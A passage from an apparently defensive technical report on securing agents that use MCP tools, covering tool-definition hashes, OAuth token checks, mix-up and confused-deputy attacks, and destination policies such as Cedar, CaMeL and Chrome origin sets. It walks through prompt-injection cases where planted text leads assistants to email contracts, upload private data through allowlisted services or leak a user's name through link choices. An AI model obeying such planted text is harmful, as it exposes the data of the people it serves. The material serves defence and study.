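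Sharif's hash covers a tool's description, because most poisoned text goes there, but it leaves out the tool's annotations, so a server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing the hash. The steps in the March draft also have the host compare the hash that the server sends but never recalculate it, so a malicious server could sign a new description and attach the old hash. Hosts should calculate the hash themselves over the complete definition. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project, jkelly-dev1 found that a pin covering only what the approval dialog displayed caught one of eight changes.

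The specification for Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* includes a fingerprint of each tool's description and schema, which the gateway compares with a stored baseline. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes early support for a proposal that would require every MCP server to publish a hash for each tool. Published hashes would make versions easier to compare, but the host would still need its own record, because a malicious server can change a tool's definition and publish a new hash to match.

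*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) proposes that administrators keep approved servers and tool descriptions in a central registry. In one example, an insider edits the description of a company's own data tool to say that it also sends a copy to an outside "backup" service. The server and its certificate are genuine, but the description no longer matches the approved copy. Agents that find tools through the registry would see the approved text. This protection depends on the registry's administrators, and in another example a rogue administrator registers a malicious server. The proposal allows for approval by two people, which would make this harder.

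Neither a pin nor a registry protects against text that was hostile from the start. If Weather's description contains the planted instruction on the first day and the reviewer misses it, the host stores the hash of the poisoned version, and every later check matches. Pins also do not cover tool results, which are supposed to change with each forecast. Honest servers trigger alerts too when they update their tools, and employees who get frequent alerts may learn to accept them without looking.

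### Whether MCP has adopted any of this

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not adopted any of these proposals by late November 2026. A copy of its official proposal index from 28 November has no accepted or final entry for server attestation, signed tool definitions or pinned hashes. That copy shows only accepted and final proposals, so some of these may still be open. SEP-1766, which covers published tool hashes, was open on 1 May. Metere writes that the admission scheme has not yet gone to MCP's maintainers, but the paper's acknowledgements mention a companion proposal numbered 2809.

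A proposal can stay open for a long time. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal with no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, but its supporters can revive it if they later find one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, sets the next release for 30 March 2027. Its security priorities are DPoP and standard ways for agents to identify themselves to servers, which help servers check agents more than they help hosts check servers. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

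MCP now gives servers more ways to describe themselves. Since July, servers should include their name in every result. The maintainers have also finished an extension called Server Cards, which an IETF draft describes as a discovery address and a format for information about a server. A malicious server can give a false name or description, so a host still needs a signature from someone it trusts.

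Metere argues that signed statements can be useful only with a common standard, because other companies' hosts can't interpret a statement in one company's own format. This argument is a good one for signed statements, which servers have to publish, but it applies much less to closed tool lists and pins, which the host can keep without the server's cooperation. The firm could add both lists and pins to its own host today for Mail, Files and Weather.

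## Checking the claims in an access token

A closed tool list lets the host decide which tools the assistant may call. The host also attaches an access token to every call, which lets Mail and Files make their own decisions. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain a list of statements called claims and a signature from the authorization server. Mail checks the signature with the authorization server's public key and then reads the claims.

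A token for Mail might contain the following. Real issuer and audience values would start with "https".

```
{
  "iss":   "login.firm.example",
  "aud":   "mail.firm.example/mcp",
  "sub":   "employee-4821",
  "act":   { "sub": "assistant" },
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "exp":   1796119200,
  "cnf":   { "x5t#S256": "Vt4h...9sA" }
}
```

The expiry time counts seconds from the start of 1970, and this one is 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. Each claim prevents a different misuse:

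| Claim | Meaning in this token | Possible misuse if Mail ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The firm's authorization server issued it | A business partner's authorization server, which Mail trusts only for the partner's staff, issues a token for employee 4821 |
| aud (audience) | It is for Mail | Another server takes a token that the host sent it and uses it at Mail |
| sub (subject) | The call is on behalf of employee 4821 | Mail opens whichever mailbox the call's arguments name |
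| act (acting party) | The assistant is making the call | Mail cannot limit the assistant more strictly than the employee, and its log shows only the employee |
| scope | The holder may read and send mail | A token for reading mail also sends it |
| exp (expiry) | It works until 10:00 | A token from an old log file works indefinitely |
| cnf (confirmation) | It works only with the host's certificate | A thief uses a copy from another machine |

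Mail should take the employee's identity from the token and never from the arguments, because the model writes the arguments and planted text can change them. Servers that issue handles should not rely on those handles for identity either. The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol advises servers to store each handle under the user ID from the verified token, so that a handle issued for another user fails. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a handle an attacker plants or reads through prompt injection is "a valid credential", but this is true only of servers that skip this check. The check does not stop a steered assistant from misusing the employee's own handles.

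Some servers have no token to check, because authorization is optional in MCP and local servers normally get their credentials from the machine they run on. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026, though this figure does not show how many check tokens.

### Getting a token that works only at Mail

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a host gets a token for a server it has not used before. For Mail, the steps are:

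1. The host calls Mail without a token. Mail refuses and returns the address of a metadata file.
2. The host reads the name of Mail's authorization server in that file, fetches that server's own metadata and records its issuer name.
3. The host generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. The request includes a hash of the secret and a "resource" parameter that names Mail.
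4. The employee logs in and agrees. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a short-lived code and, ideally, its issuer name.
5. The host compares that name with the one it recorded in step 2.
6. The host sends the authorization server the code, the secret and the resource parameter again. The server checks the secret against the hash and returns the token.

The secret and its hash are part of a method called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 cannot exchange it for a token without the secret.

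The resource parameter, defined in Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0 (RFC 8707), specifies which audience the authorization server should put in the token. Suppose Weather replaced its API key with OAuth, named the firm's own authorization server in its metadata, and requested the scope "mail.send". Under MCP's rules, hosts must treat the scopes a server requests as authoritative. Without the resource parameter, the host might obtain a token that works at Mail and give it to Weather. With the parameter, the token's audience is Weather, so Mail rejects it.

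This protection requires an authorization server that supports the parameter. The Model Context Protocol requires the host to send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it, and requires Mail to reject any token it cannot confirm is for Mail. A firm can test its setup by requesting a token for one server and presenting it to another. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls confusion over audiences the most common exploit in production but gives no figures.

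### Confirming which authorization server replied

Weather could instead name an authorization server that its operator controls. This makes a mix-up attack possible, in which the host sends one authorization server a code issued by another. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), these attacks are more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

The host starts a login at the hostile authorization server, which redirects the employee's browser to the firm's authorization server. The hostile server passes on the hash it received from the host but requests access to Mail. The employee sees the firm's genuine login page and agrees. The firm's authorization server returns a code to the host. The host treats the code as the hostile server's reply, so it sends the code and the PKCE secret to that server. Weather's operator can exchange both for a token that gives access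 to the employee's mail.

The issuer name in step 4 is the remedy. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207; Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, 2022) standardised it. The reply from the firm's authorization server contains the firm's issuer name, but the host recorded the hostile server's name at the start. The names differ, so the host stops before sending the code anywhere. The host makes this check during login, while Mail separately checks the issuer claim inside the finished token.

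Model Context Protocol specifies what the host must do in each case:

| Server's metadata promises an issuer name | Reply contains one | Host's action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded name |
| Yes | No | Reject the reply |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded name |
| No | No | Continue |

In a mix-up attack, the host reads the hostile server's metadata, which can omit the statement that replies will include the authorization server's name. The host is therefore protected only if the firm's own authorization server includes its name in replies. The current rules recommend this but do not require it, and the maintainers expect a future revision to make it mandatory. Until then, the firm should turn this feature on if its authorization server supports it.

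### Token passthrough and token exchange

Suppose Mail keeps old messages in a separate archive service and has to search them on the employee's behalf. The easiest solution is for Mail to forward the token it received from the host. MCP calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

The token's audience is Mail, so the archive should reject it. If the archive accepts tokens for other services, anyone who steals a token from one of those services can use it at the archive. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, the archive's log may also record the wrong program as the source of the request, and a client able to use its token directly at the archive could avoid Mail's limits, such as a cap on the number of requests.

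Mail should therefore present a separate token to the archive. It can get one through OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) by sending the authorization server the employee's token and proof of its own identity. The new token has the archive as its audience and the employee as its subject. It can also list Mail as the acting party, with the assistant nested inside as the previous one. The standard allows the acting party to be left out, in which case the token identifies only the employee to the archive.

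The archive should base its decision on the employee and on Mail, the current acting party, because RFC 8693 treats earlier parties in the chain as information only. The chain contains only parties that acted with a token. Weather supplied text and never held one of these tokens, so it would not appear in the chain even if its text had caused the search.

MCP forbids token passthrough but does not specify which alternative servers should use. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), an open request asked the maintainers to support token exchange explicitly, because companies were improvising their own solutions. MCP does not require an acting-party claim, so a firm that wants to distinguish its employees from their AI assistants has to configure its authorization server to add one.

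### When every client shares one client ID

Authorization servers identify programs by a client ID. Many older services issue client IDs only to developers who register by hand, which does not suit MCP because hosts often connect to servers they have never used before. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, solves this with an OAuth proxy that registers MCP clients itself and uses one fixed client ID for all of them at the outside service.

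Such proxies can have the flaw that MCP's own documents call the confused deputy. Suppose Files is a proxy for an outside storage company, and that the employee has already connected the assistant to it. The storage company's authorization server has left a cookie in the employee's browser to remember that the employee approved Files' client ID. The guidance of the Model Context Protocol describes an attack that then works as follows:

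1. The attacker registers a new client with Files and gives an address the attacker controls as the place to send codes.
2. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this client.
3. The employee clicks the link, and the browser goes to the storage company's authorization server with Files' client ID and the old cookie.
4. The authorization server recognises the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to Files.
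5. Files exchanges that code for a storage token, creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code from Files for an access token and can now use Files as the employee.

Under Gallo's four conditions, the requester is the attacker's client, the deputy is Files, and the privilege is access to the employee's documents. PKCE does not prevent the attack because the attacker started the login and so knows the secret. The storage company's check is correct, since the employee did approve Files. The missing information is which of Files' clients the employee approved.

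Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports similar flaws in servers run by several well-known organisations, where one click on a malicious link could give an attacker access to an account. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, names the payments company Square and the website builder Wix. An attacker could bypass consent at Square, while the attack on Wix inserted a malicious cookie into the user's session.

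To fix this, Files should ask for consent separately for each client. Before it sends the browser to the storage company, Files checks whether the employee has approved that client. If not, it shows a page with the client's name, the access it is requesting and the address that will receive the code. Files must also check that the address exactly matches the registered one. It may start tracking the login only after the employee agrees, because otherwise an attacker could craft a link that skips the page.

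The employee still has to notice that something is wrong, and an attacker can pick a familiar name for the client. Sometimes the address doesn't reveal the attack either. Newer clients can identify themselves with a metadata document at a web address instead of registering. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification warns that an attacker with a program on the user's machine can present a genuine client's document and receive the authorization code locally. The consent page then shows the genuine client's name.

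### Amazon's external IDs and source accounts

Amazon Web Services had the same problem before MCP existed, and also calls it the confused deputy. Suppose the firm hires a monitoring company that checks many customers' Amazon accounts. The firm gives the monitoring company a role, which is a set of permissions it can use temporarily. A rival that also uses the monitoring company enters the name of the firm's role in its own settings there. The monitoring company then reads the firm's account and shows the results to the rival.

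To prevent this, the monitoring company gives each customer a unique external ID and includes it whenever it uses a role for that customer. The firm configures its role to accept only requests that include the firm's ID. When the monitoring company tries to use the firm's role for the rival, it sends the rival's ID, and Amazon refuses the request. The ID does not have to be secret, because a customer cannot choose which ID the monitoring company sends.

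Amazon's own services can also be deputies, such as when a logging service writes to a customer's storage. The customer can add a source-account condition so that the storage accepts the logging service only when it is working for the customer's account.

Consent per client, external IDs and source accounts all let the party that grants access see whom the deputy is serving. They work because the deputy can reliably identify whom it is serving. Files can identify which client started a login, and the monitoring company knows which customer's settings it is using. The assistant cannot reliably identify who caused a call to Mail.

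### How MCP's rules developed

MCP got its first authorization rules in March 2025 and has revised them three times since:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Introduced OAuth and made MCP servers responsible for issuing tokens |
| 18 June 2025 | Moved that job to separate authorization servers, required the resource parameter and added a page of security guidance |
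| 25 November 2025 | Let hosts ask for scopes as they need them and recommended metadata documents for identifying clients |
| 28 July 2026 | Required hosts to check issuer names in replies and to keep client credentials separate for each authorization server |

The June change brought MCP closer to ordinary OAuth. According to Parecki (2025), MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins. In the MCP changelog, the stated purpose of the resource parameter is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

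*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the issuer check in March 2026, and the July revision added it to the rules. That revision also deprecated dynamic client registration, which the attacker uses in step 1 of the proxy attack. Servers may keep it for compatibility, and the attack still works against vulnerable proxies that do. A proxy that accepts metadata documents from unknown clients needs the same consent page, because an attacker can publish a document as easily as register a client.

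### When every claim is true

When the steered assistant mails out the client contract, Mail receives the sample token and has no reason to refuse the call. The firm's authorization server issued the token for Mail, with the employee using the assistant as the subject and the assistant as the acting party. The scope includes sending mail, the token has not expired, and the host has the matching certificate.

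Narrower scopes would sometimes help. If the assistant only had to read mail, a token without "mail.send" would have blocked the theft. MCP recommends that hosts start with few scopes and request more when they need them. If a call needs a scope the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The host can then ask the authorization server for a new token.

However, under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, the host should request its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it keeps permissions it still needs. A token can therefore gain permissions during the day. If the employee asks the assistant to send one email in the morning, planted text can cause it to send another in the afternoon, as long as the host still has a valid token. Planted text can also trigger a call that makes the host request more access. The employee may then see a consent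 page, but it lists only a general permission, such as sending mail, without showing the recipient or the attachment.

Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, while an agent may use it hundreds of calls later in ways the person never imagined. OAuth can confirm that a grant is valid, but it "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

### Proof-of-Continuity

Gallo argued in July 2026 that this limit applies to every system that bases its decisions only on what the caller holds. A privilege is made up of an operation *o* and a resource *r*. Gallo adds a third element, the lineage *ℓ*, which is the chain of steps that led to a particular use of the privilege.

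Let *A*(*o*, *r*, *ℓ*) be 1 if a policy allows a use and 0 if it refuses. A policy based on possession ignores the lineage, so there is some function *B* for which *A*(*o*, *r*, *ℓ*) = *B*(*o*, *r*). For any two lineages *ℓ* and *ℓ′*, it follows that

*A*(*o*, *r*, *ℓ*) = *B*(*o*, *r*) = *A*(*o*, *r*, *ℓ′*).

A scope as broad as "mail.send" covers both an email the employee wanted and one that Weather caused, so the policy has to allow both or refuse both. Tying the token to the host's key does not change this, because the same host sends both emails.

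The result follows almost directly from the definition, since a policy that ignores history cannot depend on it. It is still useful because it shows that identifying the caller better cannot completely solve the problem. But it applies only to uses of the same privilege. If the resource includes the recipient, an email to a colleague and an email to the attacker are different privileges, and an ordinary rule can allow one and refuse the other. Lineage is necessary only when the same action on the same resource is sometimes wanted and sometimes not, such as when a firm wants a contract sent to the client only after the firm has approved it.

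Gallo's proposal, Proof-of-Continuity, starts from the rights that a request needs, *C*₀, which may be only a small part of the employee's rights. Each later step *i* + 1 must come with evidence that step *i* caused it, and its rights must satisfy

*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ.

So no step can use a right that was missing at the start. If the employee asks the assistant to tell a colleague when the site visit begins, *C*₀ might contain only the right to email that colleague. The right to read the contract is not in *C*₀, so the system refuses that step even if the employee's token for Files allows it.

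As with capabilities, untrusted text must not influence the decision about what the task needs, so a component separate from the assistant's model would have to work out *C*₀. If the firm instead sets *C*₀ to everything the employee is allowed to do, the theft satisfies every condition, because the employee is allowed to read the contract and send mail.

A program may have good reasons to act on its own behalf, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote its statistics, and such actions start a new lineage with the program's own rights. Gallo also acknowledges that a misled program could classify a harmful action as its own and so avoid the limits of the original request, but leaves it to the surrounding system to prevent this. The risk is greatest for agents that run on a shared API key with broad access, since a new lineage could start with all of that access.

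### A new token for every call

Another approach is to issue a separate token for each tool call. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *MCP Tool Governance Demo with Agent Trust* presents preview software that does this. The software is not part of MCP. When the model chooses a tool, the host checks whether its policy lets this agent perform this action with this tool. If so, the host creates a token that names the tool and the action, works once, and expires after 30 to 120 seconds. The server checks the token and then applies its own policy.

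A stolen token is of little use under this scheme. In the demonstration, the server rejected a token on its second use. When a data-analysis agent tried to send email, the policy also blocked the call before the host had created a token. Each token can include a task ID, which helps an investigator put the calls in order.

The demonstration signs its tokens with a key that the host and the server share, and its documentation recommends key pairs for real use. The firm would need key pairs, because if the host shared one key with Mail and Weather, Weather could write its own tokens for Mail.

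None of the demonstration's scenarios includes planted text. In one, a user asked a language model to email someone, and the policy blocked the request only because that agent had no permission to send any email. A customer-support agent in the same demonstration does have permission. If planted text led it to send an email, the host would create a valid token for the call. Similarly, the firm's assistant would get one new token to read the contract and another to email it out. The task ID would not reveal the theft either, because the host would assign the same ID to the calls Weather caused and to the employee's own.

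These tokens can also contain limits, such as a maximum number of results, and a firm could add one that names the permitted recipient. If the host copied the recipient from the model's call, the token would authorise the attacker's address. The limit would stop the theft only if the host took the recipient from a source that Weather's text could not change, such as the employee's own selection or the firm's list of client addresses.

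## Rules on where data and actions may go

A limit on recipients is a rule about a call's destination, which is where it sends data or takes effect. A legitimate call to Mail and one steered by an attacker can pass the same identity and token checks, but their arguments differ, so a rule can check whether the recipient is allowed.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that, like the blind copy, change only an argument. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and planted text leads the agent to propose the same payment to a different account.

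### Four levels of destination

A rule can describe a destination at four levels of detail:

| Level | Example | What a rule can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network host | mail.firm.example | The host name of each connection | Any misuse of a permitted host |
| Tool server | Mail and its tool for sending | The server and tool in each call | A harmful argument in a permitted call |
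| Account or recipient | A colleague's address | The recipient in the arguments, or the account behind a credential | Harmful content sent to a permitted recipient |
| Resource within a service | One folder in Files | The folder, document or repository in the arguments | Other people's access to that resource |

Firms usually restrict which network hosts their systems may connect to with an outgoing proxy, a program that relays outside connections and refuses any host not on an allowlist. The NSA recommends such a proxy for MCP systems, with rules for specific web addresses and access methods. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check those details, because otherwise it can read little more than the host name.

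Network rules are most useful for agents that can run code or open web pages. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid a theft among ordinary setup steps. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had nothing unusual to detect. A proxy that refused the outside address would have blocked the upload, but it would not stop Weather's theft, because the host connects only to Files and Mail, and Mail then delivers the contract.

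The rules in Microsoft's draft gateway specification mostly depend on which tool is called. The gateway refuses tools on a deny list, then refuses tools missing from the allowlist, asks for approval if a tool is on a list of sensitive ones, and finally limits the number of calls. An empty allowlist permits every tool. None of these steps checks the recipient, although the approval function receives the arguments and a developer could add a check there.

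A rule that limits who can receive a message can fail if opening the message triggers a connection to another server. Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and that those emails could include images from outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the image request could send the attacker a download link for the user's files.

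Stopping the GitHub attack would have required a rule at the fourth level, because the public and private repositories were on the same server under the same account. In the firm, a rule might let the assistant write only to the employee's own project folder. If the employee has shared that folder with an outside contractor, the contractor can read anything the assistant writes there, so the rule must also account for the folder's sharing settings.

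### A rule for Mail

Cedar is a policy language that Amazon developed for decisions about access. A short Cedar rule for Mail could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Server::"Mail"
) when {
  context.allowed.containsAll(context.recipients)
};
```

The first three lines in the brackets name the assistant, the action and the server. The condition is true only if every recipient of the email is in the set of allowed addresses. The host fills in both sets. It takes "recipients" from the call the model wrote, and "allowed" from a source that planted text cannot change. Suppose the allowed set contains the colleague's address and the client's:

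| Call | Recipients | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's note about the site visit | colleague@firm.example | Allow |
| The theft of the contract | drop@outside.example | Deny |
| The note with a blind copy | colleague@firm.example, drop@outside.example | Deny |

Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, so the firm does not need a separate rule against unknown addresses.

Small mistakes would make the attack possible again. With "containsAny" in place of "containsAll", one permitted recipient would be enough for the email to be allowed, and the blind copy would go out. The same would happen if the host collected addresses only from the "to" field. A rule that accepted every address ending in "firm.example" would also accept one at "notfirm.example", which an attacker could register.

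The rule does not depend on what the email contains, so Weather could still get the assistant to send one client's contract to another client on the list. That would harm the firm even if Weather's operator gained nothing. The rule also covers only Mail, so if Files has a tool for sharing documents with outsiders, that tool needs its own rule.

### Where the allowed addresses come from

The simplest source of allowed addresses is a fixed list, such as the firm's directory of staff and clients. It is easy to inspect and does not depend on a model. But it allows every address for every task, so a note meant for one colleague could go to any of a thousand clients. The assistant must also be unable to edit the list. If it has a tool for adding contacts, planted text could lead it to add the attacker's address and then send the email there.

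The employee's request can supply a much shorter list. In ToolFence, a language model reads the request and a set of tool schemas that the firm controls, then lists which tools the task needs and where each sensitive argument may come from. This model never reads untrusted text, so neither Weather's description nor its forecasts can add a recipient. Ordinary software then checks every proposed call against these limits. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named on a particular bill, the limits require the account number to come from that bill.

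Tasks sometimes need a permission that the first model left out. ToolFence then has another isolated model review the proposed call, and this reviewer may extend the limits. This adds flexibility, but the steered agent writes the proposal, so an attacker may be able to use the proposal to influence the reviewer. Li, Cao and Xiao report that with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of honest tasks completed fell by 2.0 percentage points.

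A third approach is to fix the whole sequence of calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, does this.

### CaMeL step by step

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One plans the task without ever reading untrusted data, and the other reads that data but has no tools. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the client's address in some meeting notes and tell the client when the site visit starts.

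1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract("the client's email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body="The visit starts at ten.")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It gets the notes from Files and attaches two tags to them, one for where they came from and one for who may read them.
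3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the notes to the other model, which returns an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the notes.
5. Before the third line runs, a policy function receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their tags. It returns "allow" or "deny".

Let *S*(*v*) be the set of sources of a value *v*, and *R*(*v*) the set of people who may read it. When a program combines values *v*₁ and *v*₂ into *v*, the safe rule is to keep all the sources and only the readers the two have in common:

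*S*(*v*) = *S*(*v*₁) ∪ *S*(*v*₂) and *R*(*v*) = *R*(*v*₁) ∩ *R*(*v*₂).

A policy for sending email could then require both

*S*(recipient) ⊆ *T* and recipient ∈ *R*(body),

where *T* is the set of trusted sources. If the employee and the client may read the contract, and anyone may read the start time, then only the employee and the client may receive an email that contains both. The policy would therefore refuse to send one client's contract to another, which the Cedar rule would allow.

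An instruction in the meeting notes cannot add a call to the program, because the planning model has already written it. The instruction could still make the other model return the attacker's address. The tag shows that this address came from the notes, and if the firm does not trust the notes as a source of addresses, the policy blocks the email. It does the same when the address is correct, so such policies also block legitimate tasks.

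CaMeL gives less protection if a malicious server can put text directly into the planning model's input. The planning model needs descriptions of the available tools, and in MCP each server writes its own. If the input included Weather's description, the planted text could influence the program itself. To prevent this, the firm would need to supply its own descriptions, much as ToolFence relies on schemas that the firm controls.

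### CaMeL's results and what followed

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a different kind of check for agents that maintain machinery. That figure dates from 2025, and later test results are less favourable.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each model. They also cite results on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where a similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

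CaMeL's policies stopped few extra attacks. Of the attacks that ran to completion, 5 of 622 succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan first was usually enough to stop the attack. However, these attacks came from a fixed set. An attacker who knew how CaMeL worked would concentrate on changing the arguments of planned tool calls, and the policies would probably matter more.

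Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tagging. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL's software treated the result as trusted, so an address could lose the tag that the policy depends on. Another gap involves variables that a program leaves unchanged. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

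Later systems try to keep CaMeL's separation while making it faster or more precise. Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before any of it runs. One of their rules requires every direct message to have a trusted recipient, on every possible path through the program. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can rewrite the program. This avoids starting a task that the policy would stop halfway, but rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a document, can only be checked when the program runs.

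*PACE* (2026) lists several more successors, including Progent, which applies rules to tool names and arguments, and Auth-Graph, which records where a value came from separately from what the user authorised. This separation is useful because a value can come from an untrusted file and still be what the user asked the agent to use. Speed has also improved. Li, Cao and Xiao timed a subset of tests and found that tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL.

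### Chrome's origin sets

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. An agent in the browser weakens this protection because it can use the sites where the user is logged in, reading a page on one and typing what it learned into another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced Google's response, Agent Origin Sets. An origin is the combination of a site's protocol, host name and port.

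For each task, Chrome keeps two sets of origins. The agent may only read from origins in the read-only set, but may read, click and type on those in the read-writable set. Suppose the employee asks the agent to look up train times on one site and enter them in the firm's travel system. The train site belongs in the read-only set and the travel system in the read-writable set. If the train site's page contains an advertisement from an origin in neither set, Chrome does not show the advertisement to the model.

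The agent can propose a new origin during the task, but a separate component decides whether it is relevant. That component does not read web content, so text on a page cannot directly influence its decision. Chrome also limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, since a generated address could contain private data.

Google's first version implemented only part of the announced design. It tracked the read-writable set, which limited where the agent could act, but kept no separate list of sites the agent could only read. Parker expected Google to adjust the checks after seeing how they affected people's tasks, and gave no figures for blocked attacks or blocked tasks.

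Origins are also too broad for some decisions. If the employee's task involves a webmail site, that site has to be in the read-writable set, which then allows emails to the attacker as well as to colleagues. Chrome has other checks for this case. A second model, which receives a description of each proposed action but no web content, can veto the action, and the agent is supposed to get the user's permission before it sends a message.

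*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study, demonstrated the theft of data from one site to another in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. The researchers found that the conditions for such a theft also existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, if a prompt injection succeeded. They completed the theft only in Atlas, so the study does not show that an attacker could get past Chrome's other checks.

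### Leaks through permitted services

A service on the allowlist may also host the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* documented this in October 2025. Claude could run code in a sandbox that, by default, could reach only a short list of domains, mostly for installing software packages. Anthropic's API was on the list. Instructions in a document led Claude to save a user's private data to a file and upload it to Anthropic with the attacker's API key. The attacker could then download the file, which could be up to 30 MB, from their own account.

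Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within an hour, then said five days later that it should not have. According to Willison, the security company PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that the same route worked in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers.

Anthropic reports that in the Cowork case, the proxy found the destination on its allowlist and let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as "a capability grant", because permitting a domain makes every function on that domain available to an attacker. Cowork's proxy now restricts requests to Anthropic's API by account rather than by host. It passes only requests that carry the token issued for that session, so it rejects the attacker's key.

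Other companies have permitted services that anyone can use to receive data. The email program Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which let an attacker send the contents of emails to a Google Form. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data. Willison describes all three cases, which date from September 2025 to January 2026. Regular reviews of the list would have caught the expired domain, but docs.google.com was a reasonable entry for many purposes.

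Redirects can also get past an allowlist, because a link to a permitted site may forward the visitor somewhere else. The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT always accepted links from bing.com, including links that Bing used to forward people to other websites. A check that reads only the original link cannot catch an ordinary redirect, but an outgoing proxy can, because the second site requires a new connection. Neither helps if the permitted service fetches the second site itself, so Cowork's proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers do this.

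A web address can carry stolen data, because a site's owner can record every address that visitors request. OpenAI therefore checks the complete address instead of the site's reputation (*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026). An agent may open an address automatically if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it in public. An address that contains a user's private data is unlikely to pass this check. OpenAI also rejected a strict list of trusted sites because it would cause frequent false alarms.

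An agent can reveal private data even by choosing which public addresses to visit. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so a malicious site offered one link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it fetches.

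If each request goes to one of *k* links, then *n* requests can transmit up to *n* log₂ *k* bits. With 26 links, a ten-letter name takes ten requests and about 47 bits. A 20,000-letter contract would take 20,000 requests, which a limit on calls would stop. Checks on complete addresses therefore protect long documents much better than they protect names or short passwords.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests that OpenAI could reduce this leak further by stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. It also warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may build products without it. This concern is realistic, because the Claude file upload route that a researcher had reported for one product worked in a different product three months later.

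### Destinations that nobody could list in advance

Some legitimate tasks need a destination that appears only in untrusted text. If a new customer writes to the firm and the employee asks the assistant to reply, the address comes from a stranger's email. Li, Cao and Xiao give the example of a website that emails the user a login code and asks for it on a confirmation page, so the agent has to act on outside instructions to finish the login.

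*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way, which helps explain CaMeL's early success on AgentDojo. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks involve shopping, software projects and daily errands, with useful instructions in the outside text. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted these 60 tasks by how much the user specified. The request left an argument open in 30 of them, left the action itself open in 12, and gave all the details in only 18.

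The share of AgentDyn's honest tasks that agents completed, with no attack under way, fell sharply under rules that depend on an early plan or narrow permissions:

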